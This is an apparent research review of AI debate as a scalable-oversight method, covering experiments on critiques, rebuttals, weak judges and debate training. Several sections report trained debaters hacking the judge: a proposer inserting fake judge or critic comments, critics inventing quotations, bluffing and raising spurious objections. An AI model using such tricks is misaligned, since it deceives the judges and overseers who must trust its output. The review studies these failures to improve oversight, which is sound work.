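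It would also have to be large. Each version would need about 1,440 verdicts for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 84%. Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates in about six months. AI judges could provide enough verdicts cheaply, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo responded differently from each other to longer debates, and neither reliably predicts how people would respond.

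## Do rebuttals help a judge who can see everything?

A judge who already has the whole problem and the whole proposed answer doesn't need a second round to reveal more evidence, so a rebuttal has to help in some other way, such as by exposing a false objection. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate does little for such judges overall. The most direct test of rebuttals came in 2026, when Elasky and colleagues published results on code and logic in May and added mathematics in a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

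### Four versions of each debate

The code tasks are 976 problems from programming contests, and a program is right if it passes a set of hidden tests. The logic tasks are the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The mathematics tasks are competition problems with a single final answer. Elasky and colleagues had left these out in May because unchecked reasoning can still produce the right final number. In one of their pilot debates, the whole solution depended on one step, which the critic accepted without testing, and the number was right anyway.

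One model plays both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer is the judge. The gap in ability is widest on the logic puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 62.5% alone and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solves 12.5%. On code, the debaters' solve rates are 9 to 13 percentage points higher than their judges'.

The judge decides whether the proposed answer is right after reading one of four things:

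- the answer alone;
- the answer and the proposer's speeches in its defence, which is open consultancy;
- the answer and one critique, which is the single-critique protocol;
- the answer, the critique and two rounds of rebuttals, in which both debaters write at the same time.

The researchers report macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two scores. For wrong answers, the score is

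F1 = 2c / (2c + m + f),

where c is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, m is the number it accepts by mistake, and f is the number of right answers it rejects by mistake. The score for right answers works the same way with the roles swapped. A judge that accepted everything would be right about 60.8% of Opus 4.6's answers, but it would score zero on the wrong ones, so its macro-F1 would be only 0.378.

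| Task | Debaters and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
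| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

### What the rebuttals changed

Full debate scores higher than a single critique in four of the eight rows and lower in the other four. The two are within 0.02 of each other in every row except the smaller Qwen pairing on mathematics, where full debate scores 0.05 lower.

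For the stronger models, these averages don't hide many changed verdicts that cancel out. The judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 99.2% of questions for Gemini (all but one of 120 puzzles), 94.1% for Opus and 96.3% for the larger Qwen pairing on code. The rebuttals roughly doubled the amount of text the models processed, and for Opus they raised the cost of judging a puzzle from $0.76 to $1.55.

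However, most of these debates had no disagreement for the rebuttals to resolve. The critic may agree with the proposer, and on code and logic it did so in 67–82% of debates. Neither side can change position afterwards, so in those debates both models defended the same verdict in their rebuttals.

The proposer's replies also had few wrongly rejected answers to correct. After one critique, the judges rejected right answers in none of the verdicts for Gemini, 0.8% for Opus and 3.4% for the larger Qwen pairing. They accepted wrong answers more often, in 9.2%, 19.2% and 7.9% of cases. The critics had endorsed wrong answers at almost the same rates, so in most of these cases probably nobody objected. A comparison limited to the answers that the critic disputed would test rebuttals better.

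The smaller Qwen pairing comes closest to one. Its critic invented objections to right answers in 10.7% of all debates on code, the highest rate in the study. The rebuttals reversed 132 of the judge's 988 verdicts, turning 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections. The proposer's replies helped about as many wrong answers as right ones, since wrongful rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5% of verdicts while wrongful acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9%.

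The transcripts include rebuttals that should have mattered. In one gpt-oss debate, the critic pointed out in its last speech that the program gave the wrong output when the input was 0. The judge then drew up a table that included a special rule for 0, which the program didn't have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. In a Qwen debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand, forgot to lower a counter, and rejected the program. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace.

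More discussion also gave the judge more chances to make its own mistakes. Elasky and colleagues looked at cases where both debaters rightly endorsed a program and the Qwen judge accepted it after the critique but rejected it after the rebuttals. The judge had often invented a bug. In one case, it objected that a line of code would overwrite the last item in a list, although the previous line prevented this. The judge's instructions told it to construct its own test and be suspicious of the proposer's defence. When the researchers removed these instructions, full debate's score rose from 0.833 to 0.847, the same as a single critique's.

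### When is the critique itself worth having?

A single critique raised the larger Qwen judge's score on code from 0.661 to 0.846 but did not help gpt-oss. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

In every pairing, the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them. On their own, the debaters solved 60–74% of the problems, but as critics they classified 76–91% of the answers correctly. This advantage wasn't enough, since two of the pairings had it and gained nothing. The pairings that gained differed from those two in how far the critic outperformed a judge who saw only the answer.

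The table below compares the two. The critics' scores are calculated from the published counts of their right and wrong endorsements and objections. The last two columns show how often the judge checked something itself, such as by running through the program with a particular input, when it reached a correct verdict.

| Pairing | Judge alone | Critic | Judge after critique | Checked, answer only | Checked, after critique |
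|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, logic | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 78% | 100% |
| Opus, logic | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 98% | 100% |
| Larger Qwen, code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 94% | 97% |
| gpt-oss, code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 67% | 16% |
| Smaller Qwen, code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 61% | 25% |

Checking worked on one contest problem, which asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program treated 3 as possible. When the Qwen judge saw only the answer, it traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic gave the correct minimum. The judge then worked through the case of three nodes and a total of 3, which neither debater had tried, and rejected the program.

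For the two weaker pairings, having a critic made the judge check less often, and rebuttals partly reversed this. In full debates, gpt-oss checked 31% of the time, up from 16%, and the smaller Qwen judge checked 53% of the time, up from 25%, but their scores hardly changed. Checking more often doesn't help much if the judge makes mistakes in the checks, and in June the researchers reported that these judges made elementary arithmetic errors.

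The checking rates are rough. Claude Opus labelled the transcripts, nobody has compared its labels with a human's, and the samples for the code tasks leave a margin of error of 10 to 13 points. The study also can't separate the two conditions, because both held in the same three of the five pairings and failed in the other two.

A follow-up test on the first condition used a stronger judge for the larger Qwen debaters' transcripts, the same 122B model that had written them. This judge scored 0.801 with the answer alone, compared with 0.661 for the weaker judge. After one critique it scored 0.847, practically the same as the weaker judge. The critique added 4.6 points instead of 18.5 because the stronger judge could already find most of the errors the critic reported.

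The second condition looks less certain since the June update, in which Elasky and colleagues report the judge's recall, the share of cases it labels correctly. For the larger Qwen pairing, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is probably because cases that fool the critic are harder. But Elasky and colleagues now think the judge is mostly "just rubber stamping", even though its transcripts are full of checks. If so, the judge adds little to the critic's verdict, and a rebuttal that corrects the critic has to persuade a judge who usually sides with the critic.

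### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Elasky and colleagues count debate as a success in five of the eight rows because it beats consultancy there. In mathematics, it wins partly because consultancy did badly. Judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend its answer than after seeing the answer alone, and Elasky and colleagues found from the transcripts that the defence had led judges to accept wrong answers.

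In mathematics, debate improved on the answer alone only for the larger Qwen pairing. For gpt-oss, the answer alone scored 0.750, the highest of the four formats, against 0.746 for full debate. For the smaller Qwen pairing, the answer alone tied with a single critique at 0.625, and full debate was five points lower. Comparing debate with consultancy would make it look useful in both cases, even though the answer alone did just as well and takes the least compute.

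A reader of the June update objected that macro-F1 favours debate over consultancy. If half the answers are correct, a judge that guesses at random will be right half the time, however many it accepts. But its macro-F1 will be 0.50 if it accepts half of them and about 0.40 if it accepts 90%. Consultancy makes judges accept more answers, so it could score worse without being less informative.

The authors replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pairing on code, where the judge accepted 79.0% of answers after a debate and 86.4% after a consultancy. Random guessing at those rates would give 0.498 and 0.487, a gap of about one point, while the actual gap was 14 points. They also calculated Youden's J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, which is zero for any random judge. By this measure, debate was significantly better in all five rows where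 they had claimed a benefit.

The reply settles the question for code and logic, where accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings. In mathematics, the reader had a point about the size of the effect, since debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points of macro-F1 but only 2.5 points of accuracy for the larger Qwen pairing. The result about rebuttals doesn't depend on the metric, because adding them changed the judge's error rate on code and logic by about one point at most.

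The same reader argued that a critic who may agree is not an opponent, that the method is really a grader with extra scaffolding, and that scalable oversight research should test the adversarial setting. The authors accepted that their debates are not adversarial. They propose a training reward in which one debater gains and the other loses when they disagree, neither gains when they agree, and both lose if they agree on something wrong. They want to compare this with a zero-sum version.

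This objection matters more for the rebuttals than for the critique, because a critic who has to attack every answer gives the proposer far more false criticisms to rebut. The experiments support dropping rebuttals when the critic is accurate and free to agree, but they provide little evidence about standard debate.

Another reader pointed out that the debaters and judge always came from the same model family. Such models may understand one another unusually well, but they may also miss the same errors. The authors thought the second was more likely and planned to test mixed families.

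All these verdicts are on fixed answers, so, as the authors stress, they don't measure what rebuttals might add in training.

### Rounds that narrow a dispute

The rebuttals in these experiments came from debaters who had already stated their case and couldn't change sides. A further message can add more if it brings a new test, corrects a misreading, or narrows the dispute by conceding a point. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, from July 2026, tests a protocol built on concessions.

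Two models answer a question independently. If their answers differ, each reads the other's reasoning, lists every specific point of disagreement, and says which model has the stronger argument on each. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They repeat this until they agree, for up to five turns, and a weaker judge then reads their final positions. The aim is to reduce the dispute to a crux, a single premise or step on which the answer depends.

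In one example, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and choose which of five numbers is an intermediate result. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7. GPT-4o chose 6, and Claude chose 3/7. After reading each other's reasoning, they swapped answers. On the next turn they swapped back. On the third turn, Claude pointed out that GPT-4o's calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, left out one of the sevens, and GPT-4o adopted 3/7.

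In a standard debate on the same puzzle, Claude gave the full solution in its first message. GPT-4o then spent four more rounds repeating that 6 was simpler and avoided fractions, but never produced a calculation that used 6. The judge was right again, but most of the later messages added nothing.

The researchers compared the two methods on 620 graduate-level multiple-choice questions on which the models disagreed and one was right. The averages cover two pairs of models and two weak judges.

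| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Five-round debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

Every debate had one right side and one wrong side, and judges who read five rounds of argument did only as well as they would have by guessing. They did better when the two models presented their cases separately. This is evidence against using long debates with very weak judges, although the study didn't test shorter debates.

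The gain from disagreement resolution came from the two models changing their minds, with almost no contribution from the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the models reached agreement in 607 of 619 discussions, and the judge accepted the shared answer in all but two of those. It had to settle a dispute only in the other 12. The experiment therefore doesn't show that weak judges can resolve a crux once the debaters have found it, which would be the main reason to use the method for oversight.

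It also leaves open whether the models were following the evidence or the stronger model, and to what extent. A second test addresses this by discarding questions until each model was right about half the time, so always siding with one model would give 50%. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons and averaged about 59%. But on the hardest set of questions, GPT-4o and Claude ended up with the right answer only about 35% of the time, so they often persuaded each other to abandon it, and a judge who accepts every agreement can't catch this.

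Disagreement resolution also stopped helping as the judge improved. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher with it than with debate, while the two stronger tiers scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower. Stronger judges seem to benefit from information in an unresolved argument that an agreed answer leaves out.

### Discussion without a judge

A separate line of research also uses the name "debate" but has no judge. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, perhaps several times, and the most common final answer wins. No copy has to defend a fixed position. This is the simplest setting for asking whether repetition helps, because in each extra round the same copies hear from one another again.

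Choi, Zhu and Li proved in 2025 that, in a simple model of discussion between agents, further rounds don't make an agent more likely to be right on average. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restates and extends their result. In the model, each agent keeps a running count of the evidence for each answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. Each round, it adds the answers it hears from its peers to the count.

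Suppose an agent has 10 counts, six of them for the right answer, so its belief is 60%. It then hears from five peers, each with a 60% chance of giving the right answer. On average, three of the five do, so the average new belief is 9/15, which is still 60%. In a particular discussion, the belief could rise to 73% if all five are right or fall to 47% if only one is.

A quantity that behaves this way is called a martingale, and a gambler's money in a fair game is an example. The result assumes that the peers' average belief equals the agent's own, which is reasonable for copies of one model. The agents do become more settled, because five new answers shift a belief much less when the total count is 100 than when it is 10. More discussion can therefore make them harder to persuade without making them more accurate.

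The model counts answers and ignores the arguments for them. Liu and colleagues add the arguments by letting each agent form its own critique of what it has read, which also adds to the counts. The expected change in the agent's belief in the right answer is then

δ / (S + C),

where S is the agent's total before the round and C is the number of counts added during it. The critique advantage, δ, is the amount the critique adds to the right answer beyond what the agent's existing belief would have given it.

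In the example, suppose the critique is worth five counts. An agent with a belief of 60% would put three of them on the right answer if it learned nothing from reading the arguments. If it puts four there, δ is 1. The total count goes from 10 to 20, and the expected belief rises by 1/20, to 65%. If δ stays at 1, the following rounds add 3.3, 2.5 and 2.0 percentage points. The total gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because each new critique is a smaller share of the accumulated evidence.

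Voting loses some of its value at the same time. Liu and colleagues show that if the answers of N agents have correlation ρ, their vote is worth about as much as a vote among N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.7 independent agents. Agents who read one another's work tend to become more alike, so accuracy can rise for a round or two and then fall.

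Their experiments fit this account fairly well. They started with three small Qwen models trained on mathematics in the usual way, and had five copies of each discuss competition problems. One round of discussion changed the average accuracy of the vote by between −0.6 and +0.8 points. They then trained the models to read two of their own solutions to a problem, usually with different answers, and work out the right one. After this training, a round of discussion raised accuracy by 1.7 to 4.9 points. With more rounds, accuracy rose and then fell on three of the four benchmarks.

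The theorem doesn't apply directly to debates with a judge, where the two sides have opposite aims and only the judge's belief counts. But a judge reading a rebuttal is in much the same position as these agents. The judge could have predicted "I still think the program is right" from the proposer's first message, so it adds nothing. An input on which the program fails is evidence no matter who mentions it.

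### Critiques that bring evidence

Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, tested the difference between evidence and opinion on data cleaning (finding and repairing errors in tables). A generator proposes the work, a critic challenges it, and the generator revises it, for up to three rounds. This study also has no judge, so the generator decides which criticisms to accept.

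They reason that a critic helps when it leads to more repairs than damage:

(1 − g) × c × r > g × (1 − c).

Here g is the share of the generator's output that was already right, c is the share the critic assesses correctly, and r is the chance that the generator fixes an error the critic has found. Suppose 80 of 100 entries are right and the critic is 90% accurate. It finds 18 of the 20 errors and wrongly attacks eight correct entries. If every error has an obvious fix, the debate repairs 18 entries and damages eight. If the generator can fix only one in five of the errors found, the debate repairs about four and still damages eight.

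The results followed this pattern. When the task was to flag errors in 100 tables, r was close to 1, because dropping a false alarm takes no skill once the critic has identified it. Debate raised Claude 4 Sonnet's F1 from 0.191 to 0.465. A majority vote among five independent attempts scored 0.176, because the attempts tended to miss the same errors.

The other main task was to write a sequence of cleaning operations, which the researchers scored by the share of operations that referred to columns in the table. Debate lowered this score for all four models, by 1.6 to 15.5 points, though none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude accepted 95.3% of the critic's feedback, and about half of the operations it added as a result had no basis in the data.

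The researchers then changed what the critic could do and how the generator responded to the critic. These are Claude's scores on the cleaning operations in a larger test.

| Arrangement | Score compared with the generator alone |
|---|---|
| The generator checks its own work by running code | −1.3 points |
| A critic who can only write | −7.0 points |
| A critic who can run code on the table | +0.3 points |
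| The same critic, but the generator accepts only feedback that cites evidence | +5.3 points |

The second and fourth differences were statistically significant. Running code didn't help without a separate critic, and a separate critic that couldn't test its objections did harm. A critic that could run code produced a clear gain only when the generator could reject unsupported feedback.

This suggests a use for message 3 that the debates on code and logic didn't allow. The proposer could correct the original answer, rather than defend it, when the critic provides a failing test, and keep it when the critic provides only an opinion. A judge would then assess the corrected answer. An experiment that keeps answers fixed can't measure the benefit of these corrections.

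Parmar and colleagues report that their condition correctly predicts whether debate helps on every type of task they studied. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they classify the critic's accuracy on each task only as high or low and use rough figures for the chance of a repair. To use the condition in practice, someone would have to measure the critic's accuracy on answers already known to be right or wrong. Elasky and colleagues recommend a similar test for debate, comparing the critic with the unaided judge on a small labelled sample before collecting any critiques.

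## Do extra rounds matter more when debaters are trained to win?

Rebuttals barely changed verdicts on fixed answers in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, but they could still matter in training, because training changes how debaters argue. Suppose an untrained critic invents a quotation in one debate out of 100. Exposing the invention in a rebuttal can change at most 1% of verdicts, which a small experiment could easily miss. But if invented quotations win, training rewards them, and eventually nearly every critique may contain one, so the same rebuttal would matter in nearly every debate.

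Proposers can exploit the judge as well. During training, a proposer tries many answers, and the ones that win become more likely. If the judge wrongly accepts a rare kind of bad answer, the proposer will tend to find and repeat it. The result is judge hacking, in which a debater wins more verdicts while being right less often.

A judge can make many mistakes and still train a proposer well. Arcadia Alignment points out that the judge's verdicts only have to be informative on average. If a judge gives right answers a 30% chance of being correct and wrong answers 10%, it rejects both, but the right answers still earn more reward. Training goes wrong when some kind of wrong answer earns more reward than right answers.

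### Selection as a stand-in for training

Arcadia Alignment studied this in 2026 without training any models. It used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the experimenter keeps the one the judge scores highest. Increasing N resembles training for longer because both make answers the judge prefers more common. Selection takes much less compute than training, and it lets the experimenter optimise the proposer and the critic separately.

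For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which came to about 52,500 messages and cost about $500. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered in one word whether the solution was right. The proposer's score was the probability of "yes" divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no".

Selection works backwards from the last message. For each critique, the proposer favours the rebuttals that maximise its own score. For each solution, the critic favours the critiques that minimise the proposer's score after rebuttal. The proposer then favours the solutions that score highest after critique and rebuttal. At each stage, "best of one" means a random choice and "best of ten" means strong optimisation.

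Here is an invented example with three solutions, two critiques of each and no rebuttals. The numbers are the proposer's scores.

| Solution | Judge alone | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average critique | Strongest critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| B (wrong, but polished) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

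A proposer who picks at random is right a third of the time. If the proposer instead draws ten times, with repeats allowed, and keeps the solution with the highest score from the judge alone, it nearly always keeps B. For N solutions ranked from worst to best, the chance that the best of n draws is the one with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

A ranks second of three, so its chance is (2/3)¹⁰ − (1/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. The proposer's average score rises from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy falls from 33% to 2%.

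When the critique is chosen at random, A has the highest average score and is selected 98% of the time with ten draws. If the critic always uses its strongest critique, all three scores fall, but A's is still the highest. The stronger critic wins more debates, but the proposer still gives the same solution.

A stronger critic would change the outcome if B scored 0.95 after one critique and 0.45 after the other. B would then beat A 0.70 to 0.65 against a random critique, but lose 0.45 to 0.55 against the strongest one. A rebuttal could also undo the benefit of the critique. If a clever reply raised B's score after critique 2 from 0.20 to 0.90, B's average would be 0.85 and the proposer would choose B again.

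### What the selection did to accuracy

The 28 questions came from three benchmarks: LiveCodeBench (programming contest problems), ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier, easier set of grid puzzles than ARC-AGI-2) and miniF2F-Lean (mathematical theorems to prove in Lean). Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 had answered correctly at least once in eight attempts, but no more than 60% of the time. Neither debater was allowed to concede, so the proposer had many false objections to answer, unlike in Elasky and colleagues' debates, where the critic could agree.

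Selecting for the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, but on LiveCodeBench it lowered accuracy while raising the proposer's win rate. Adding a critique reduced judge hacking on LiveCodeBench and Lean, where the proposer won less often but gave more correct answers. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but on Lean it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate.

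The Lean result may reflect how hard the rebuttals were to check. If the debaters disagree about what a program does with a small input, the judge can work it out from the code. But a judge without access to Lean has to take someone's word for whether its library contains a certain theorem. In practice nobody needs a debate to check a Lean proof, but the same difficulty could arise with any source the judge can't look up.

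The extra messages also gave the judge more text, so Arcadia Alignment checked whether the proposer could do as well by thinking for longer. It had Sonnet 4.6 write new solutions with a thinking budget equal to the length of the longest critique and rebuttal together. Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks, but debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, while the extra thinking did better on Lean.

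### Does the critic have to be optimised?

Adding a critique or a rebuttal often changed the proposer's accuracy, but optimising either made no detectable difference overall. A stronger critic may have helped slightly in the LiveCodeBench debates with rebuttals, but the margin of error was too wide to confirm this, partly because stronger selection relies on fewer of the sampled critiques.

Arcadia Alignment did find differences on individual LiveCodeBench questions. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten, where it was better at finding inputs that made the program fail. On another question, even the strongest critiques included no such input, and selecting for them lowered accuracy.

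One of the five questions is how many random moves it takes on average to visit every node of a tree with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. The proposer's formula, NM(NM + N − 1), fits the sample input but is wrong in general. A weak critique calculated an answer of 6 for two arms of length 1 and reported that the formula agreed. The proposer's score was 0.59. A stronger critique calculated 4 for the same case, which lowered the score to 0.

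Both calculations were wrong. The walk takes an average of three visits to the ends of the arms, with a return to the centre between visits, so the answer is 5. The stronger critique identified a case where the formula fails but gave the wrong value for it. The error did no harm here because the program was in fact wrong. But a critic selected only for persuading the judge could use the same kind of false calculation to argue against a correct program.

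A quick follow-up to Arcadia Alignment's study compared two ways of using extra critiques and rebuttals. Averaging the judge's scores over several samples helped a lot, because it reduced the noise from any one of them. Choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on LiveCodeBench when there were also rebuttals. Several independent critiques may therefore help more than one highly optimised critique, and they don't require a longer debate.

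The study has other limits. It didn't vary the debaters' prompts, and 28 questions are too few for broad conclusions, although another 30 chosen more randomly gave similar results. The debaters couldn't reason privately, so critics often listed several false flaws before finding a real one, which probably made the judge suspicious of the real one too. Selection also treats each question separately, whereas training can teach a model one trick that fools the judge on every question.

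### Training the debaters

Before 2024, attempts to train debaters had not clearly improved judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first such gain. Arnesen, Rein and Michael had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model debate copies of itself about stories hidden from the judge. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and it was trained to favor the one that left the judge more confident in its side. This training raised judges' accuracy by four percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

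The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. The consultants quoted less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. The debaters' success also carried over much more than the consultants' to a judge they had not trained against. But a second turn didn't help, and there was little sign that refutations affected the verdicts. The experiment assigned the answers, so it couldn't measure judge hacking by a proposer who chooses its own answer.

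In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues measured this by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics. They used reinforcement learning, which updates a model's parameters to make high-reward behaviour more likely. The same model played both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times. The proposer's reward was the share of favourable verdicts, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the reference answers to measure accuracy but did not show them to the judge.

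| What determined the reward | Highest accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the reference answer | 77.3% |

The critique closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the right answers. That gain is only two points, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because the analysis treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent. The critic's more important effect was to keep accuracy high after the peak, whereas a proposer trained without one learned to hack the judge and became less accurate. On questions without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training without a critic.

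The unopposed proposer learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The proposer trained against a critic did not learn to insert fake comments, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

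### Critics hack the judge too

The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to present the strongest case against every solution. The instructions made no difference in the end, because both kinds of critic earned reward only when the proposer lost. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did later. They learned to point out skipped steps and quibble over the wording of the problem.

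Kenton and colleagues report that, in preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, and accuracy then collapsed. Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake. They think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the debaters.

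They tolerate some dishonesty from the critic because they keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment, so the critique and any rebuttal matter only for their effect on that answer. They mention another training experiment, on easier mathematics, in which the proposer became more accurate even though the critic learned to make spurious objections. But if false objections defeat right and wrong answers equally often, the proposer gets no training signal that favors right answers.

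### When training benefited from a rebuttal

A rebuttal did not help the standard judge, which was still performing well without one. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge could no longer solve most problems itself and had to rely more on the debaters.

For this judge, one critique was better than none, and a critique with a rebuttal was better still. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts are no better than random, fell most slowly with a rebuttal. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. Training the proposer with the weakened judge and three messages worked almost as well as training it with the standard judge and two.

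The critic bluffed and made up quotations from the solution with or without a rebuttal. The proposer replied in capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it read both sides. The rebuttal seems to have helped by countering the critic's tricks rather than preventing them.

This may also explain why rebuttals helped on two of Arcadia Alignment's benchmarks, where the judge answered in one word without reasoning first. But letting the judge reason on LiveCodeBench hardly changed the results, except in the version with no critique. A judge may still be too weak for the task even when it can reason at length.

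A rebuttal also makes training slower. Each debate in Kenton and colleagues' method trains one randomly chosen message. Adding a rebuttal raises the number of messages from two to three, so the share of debates that train the proposer's solution falls from half to a third. The proposer therefore needs 50% more debates to get as much practice writing solutions.

The two studies reached different results on whether the critic has to be trained. Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from optimising it, but in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, debates with a fixed critic did no better than training with no critic. The difference may come from how hard the researchers optimised the proposer. Best-of-ten selection can only choose among solutions the model would already write, while long training can find new ones that a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a better critic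 may matter once the proposer has learned to exploit the current one.

Neither study went beyond the third message. Guan and Hou tried unsuccessfully to train a recursive debate, and 120 iterations of the largest version took four days. We probably won't know whether a fourth or sixth message helps in training until there are methods that need less compute.

### Opponents who never learn

These experiments start with models that already have some idea of what persuades a judge. Lechner and colleagues ask what debaters can learn if they don't know the judge's rule. In their setup, the debaters argue about one question after another and see the judge's verdicts, but are never told the right answers. A wrong answer from the proposer counts as a mistake, whatever the verdict.

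Their example of opponents who never learn uses two kinds of question. The first is a single question that can come up repeatedly, and the judge always decides it correctly whatever the debaters say. The other questions are all new, and their right answer is always "no". But the proposer has to support "no" with one of two arguments, one of which the critic can defeat. The proposer can't know which argument is safe, so it may lose half of these debates despite giving the right answer.

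The theorem assumes that opposed debaters minimise their worst-case regret, where regret is the number of debates they lose but could have won. The new questions already bring the proposer's worst-case regret to half of all debates, so it can toss a coin whenever the familiar question comes up without making its worst case any worse. This counts as optimal play, even though the proposer is wrong half the time, forever. Cooperating debaters, who try to minimise mistakes, learn the answer from the first verdict.

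Some opponents might still succeed, since a proposer could minimise regret and also remember the answer to the familiar question. The theorem shows that minimising regret isn't enough to guarantee learning. Cooperation is also hard to arrange, because the cooperating debaters have to try to minimise mistakes that they never observe. Getting AI systems to pursue the truth when nobody can check it is the problem that debate is meant to solve.

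Lechner and colleagues also show why rewarding the critic only for winning can fail. In the worst case, the proposer always makes an irrefutable case and no critic can win, so a critic that always agrees with the proposer has the same worst-case record as any other. In their example, a proposer facing such a critic can settle on a wrong answer and never have to change it, and on average at least a quarter of its answers are wrong. If the critic instead minimises the number of debates it could have won but lost, the expected total number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however many debates follow.

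### How judging errors multiply

A few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes. Suppose the same question comes up in every debate. If the right answer is "no", the judge always says "no". If it is "yes", the judge says "yes" only when a debater uses one particular argument out of 40, and the debaters don't know which one.

Cooperating debaters can try two arguments per debate, so they need 20 debates to try every argument. If they alternate between "yes" and "no" while they search, they make ten mistakes and then know the answer. But if the judge can fail to recognise the decisive argument up to five times, they have to try each argument six times to be sure. That takes 120 debates and leads to 60 mistakes, 50 more than with a judge who always recognises the decisive argument.

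In general, let d be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic strategy for cooperating debaters makes in the worst case when every verdict follows the judge's rule. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for every d, there are tasks on which any learner can be made to make at least a constant multiple of kd mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. They also give a strategy for cooperating debaters that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average.

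A learner trained on ordinary labelled examples does much better. With k wrong labels, the best methods make about k mistakes plus a slower-growing term, so over time their error rate approaches that of the labels. By contrast, in a debate with d = 10, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could leave the debaters wrong on the order of 10% of the time.

This is a worst case, in which the errors fall where they do the most damage. Random errors may be less harmful, but debaters trained to win look for the judge's weaknesses, so their judge's errors won't be random either.

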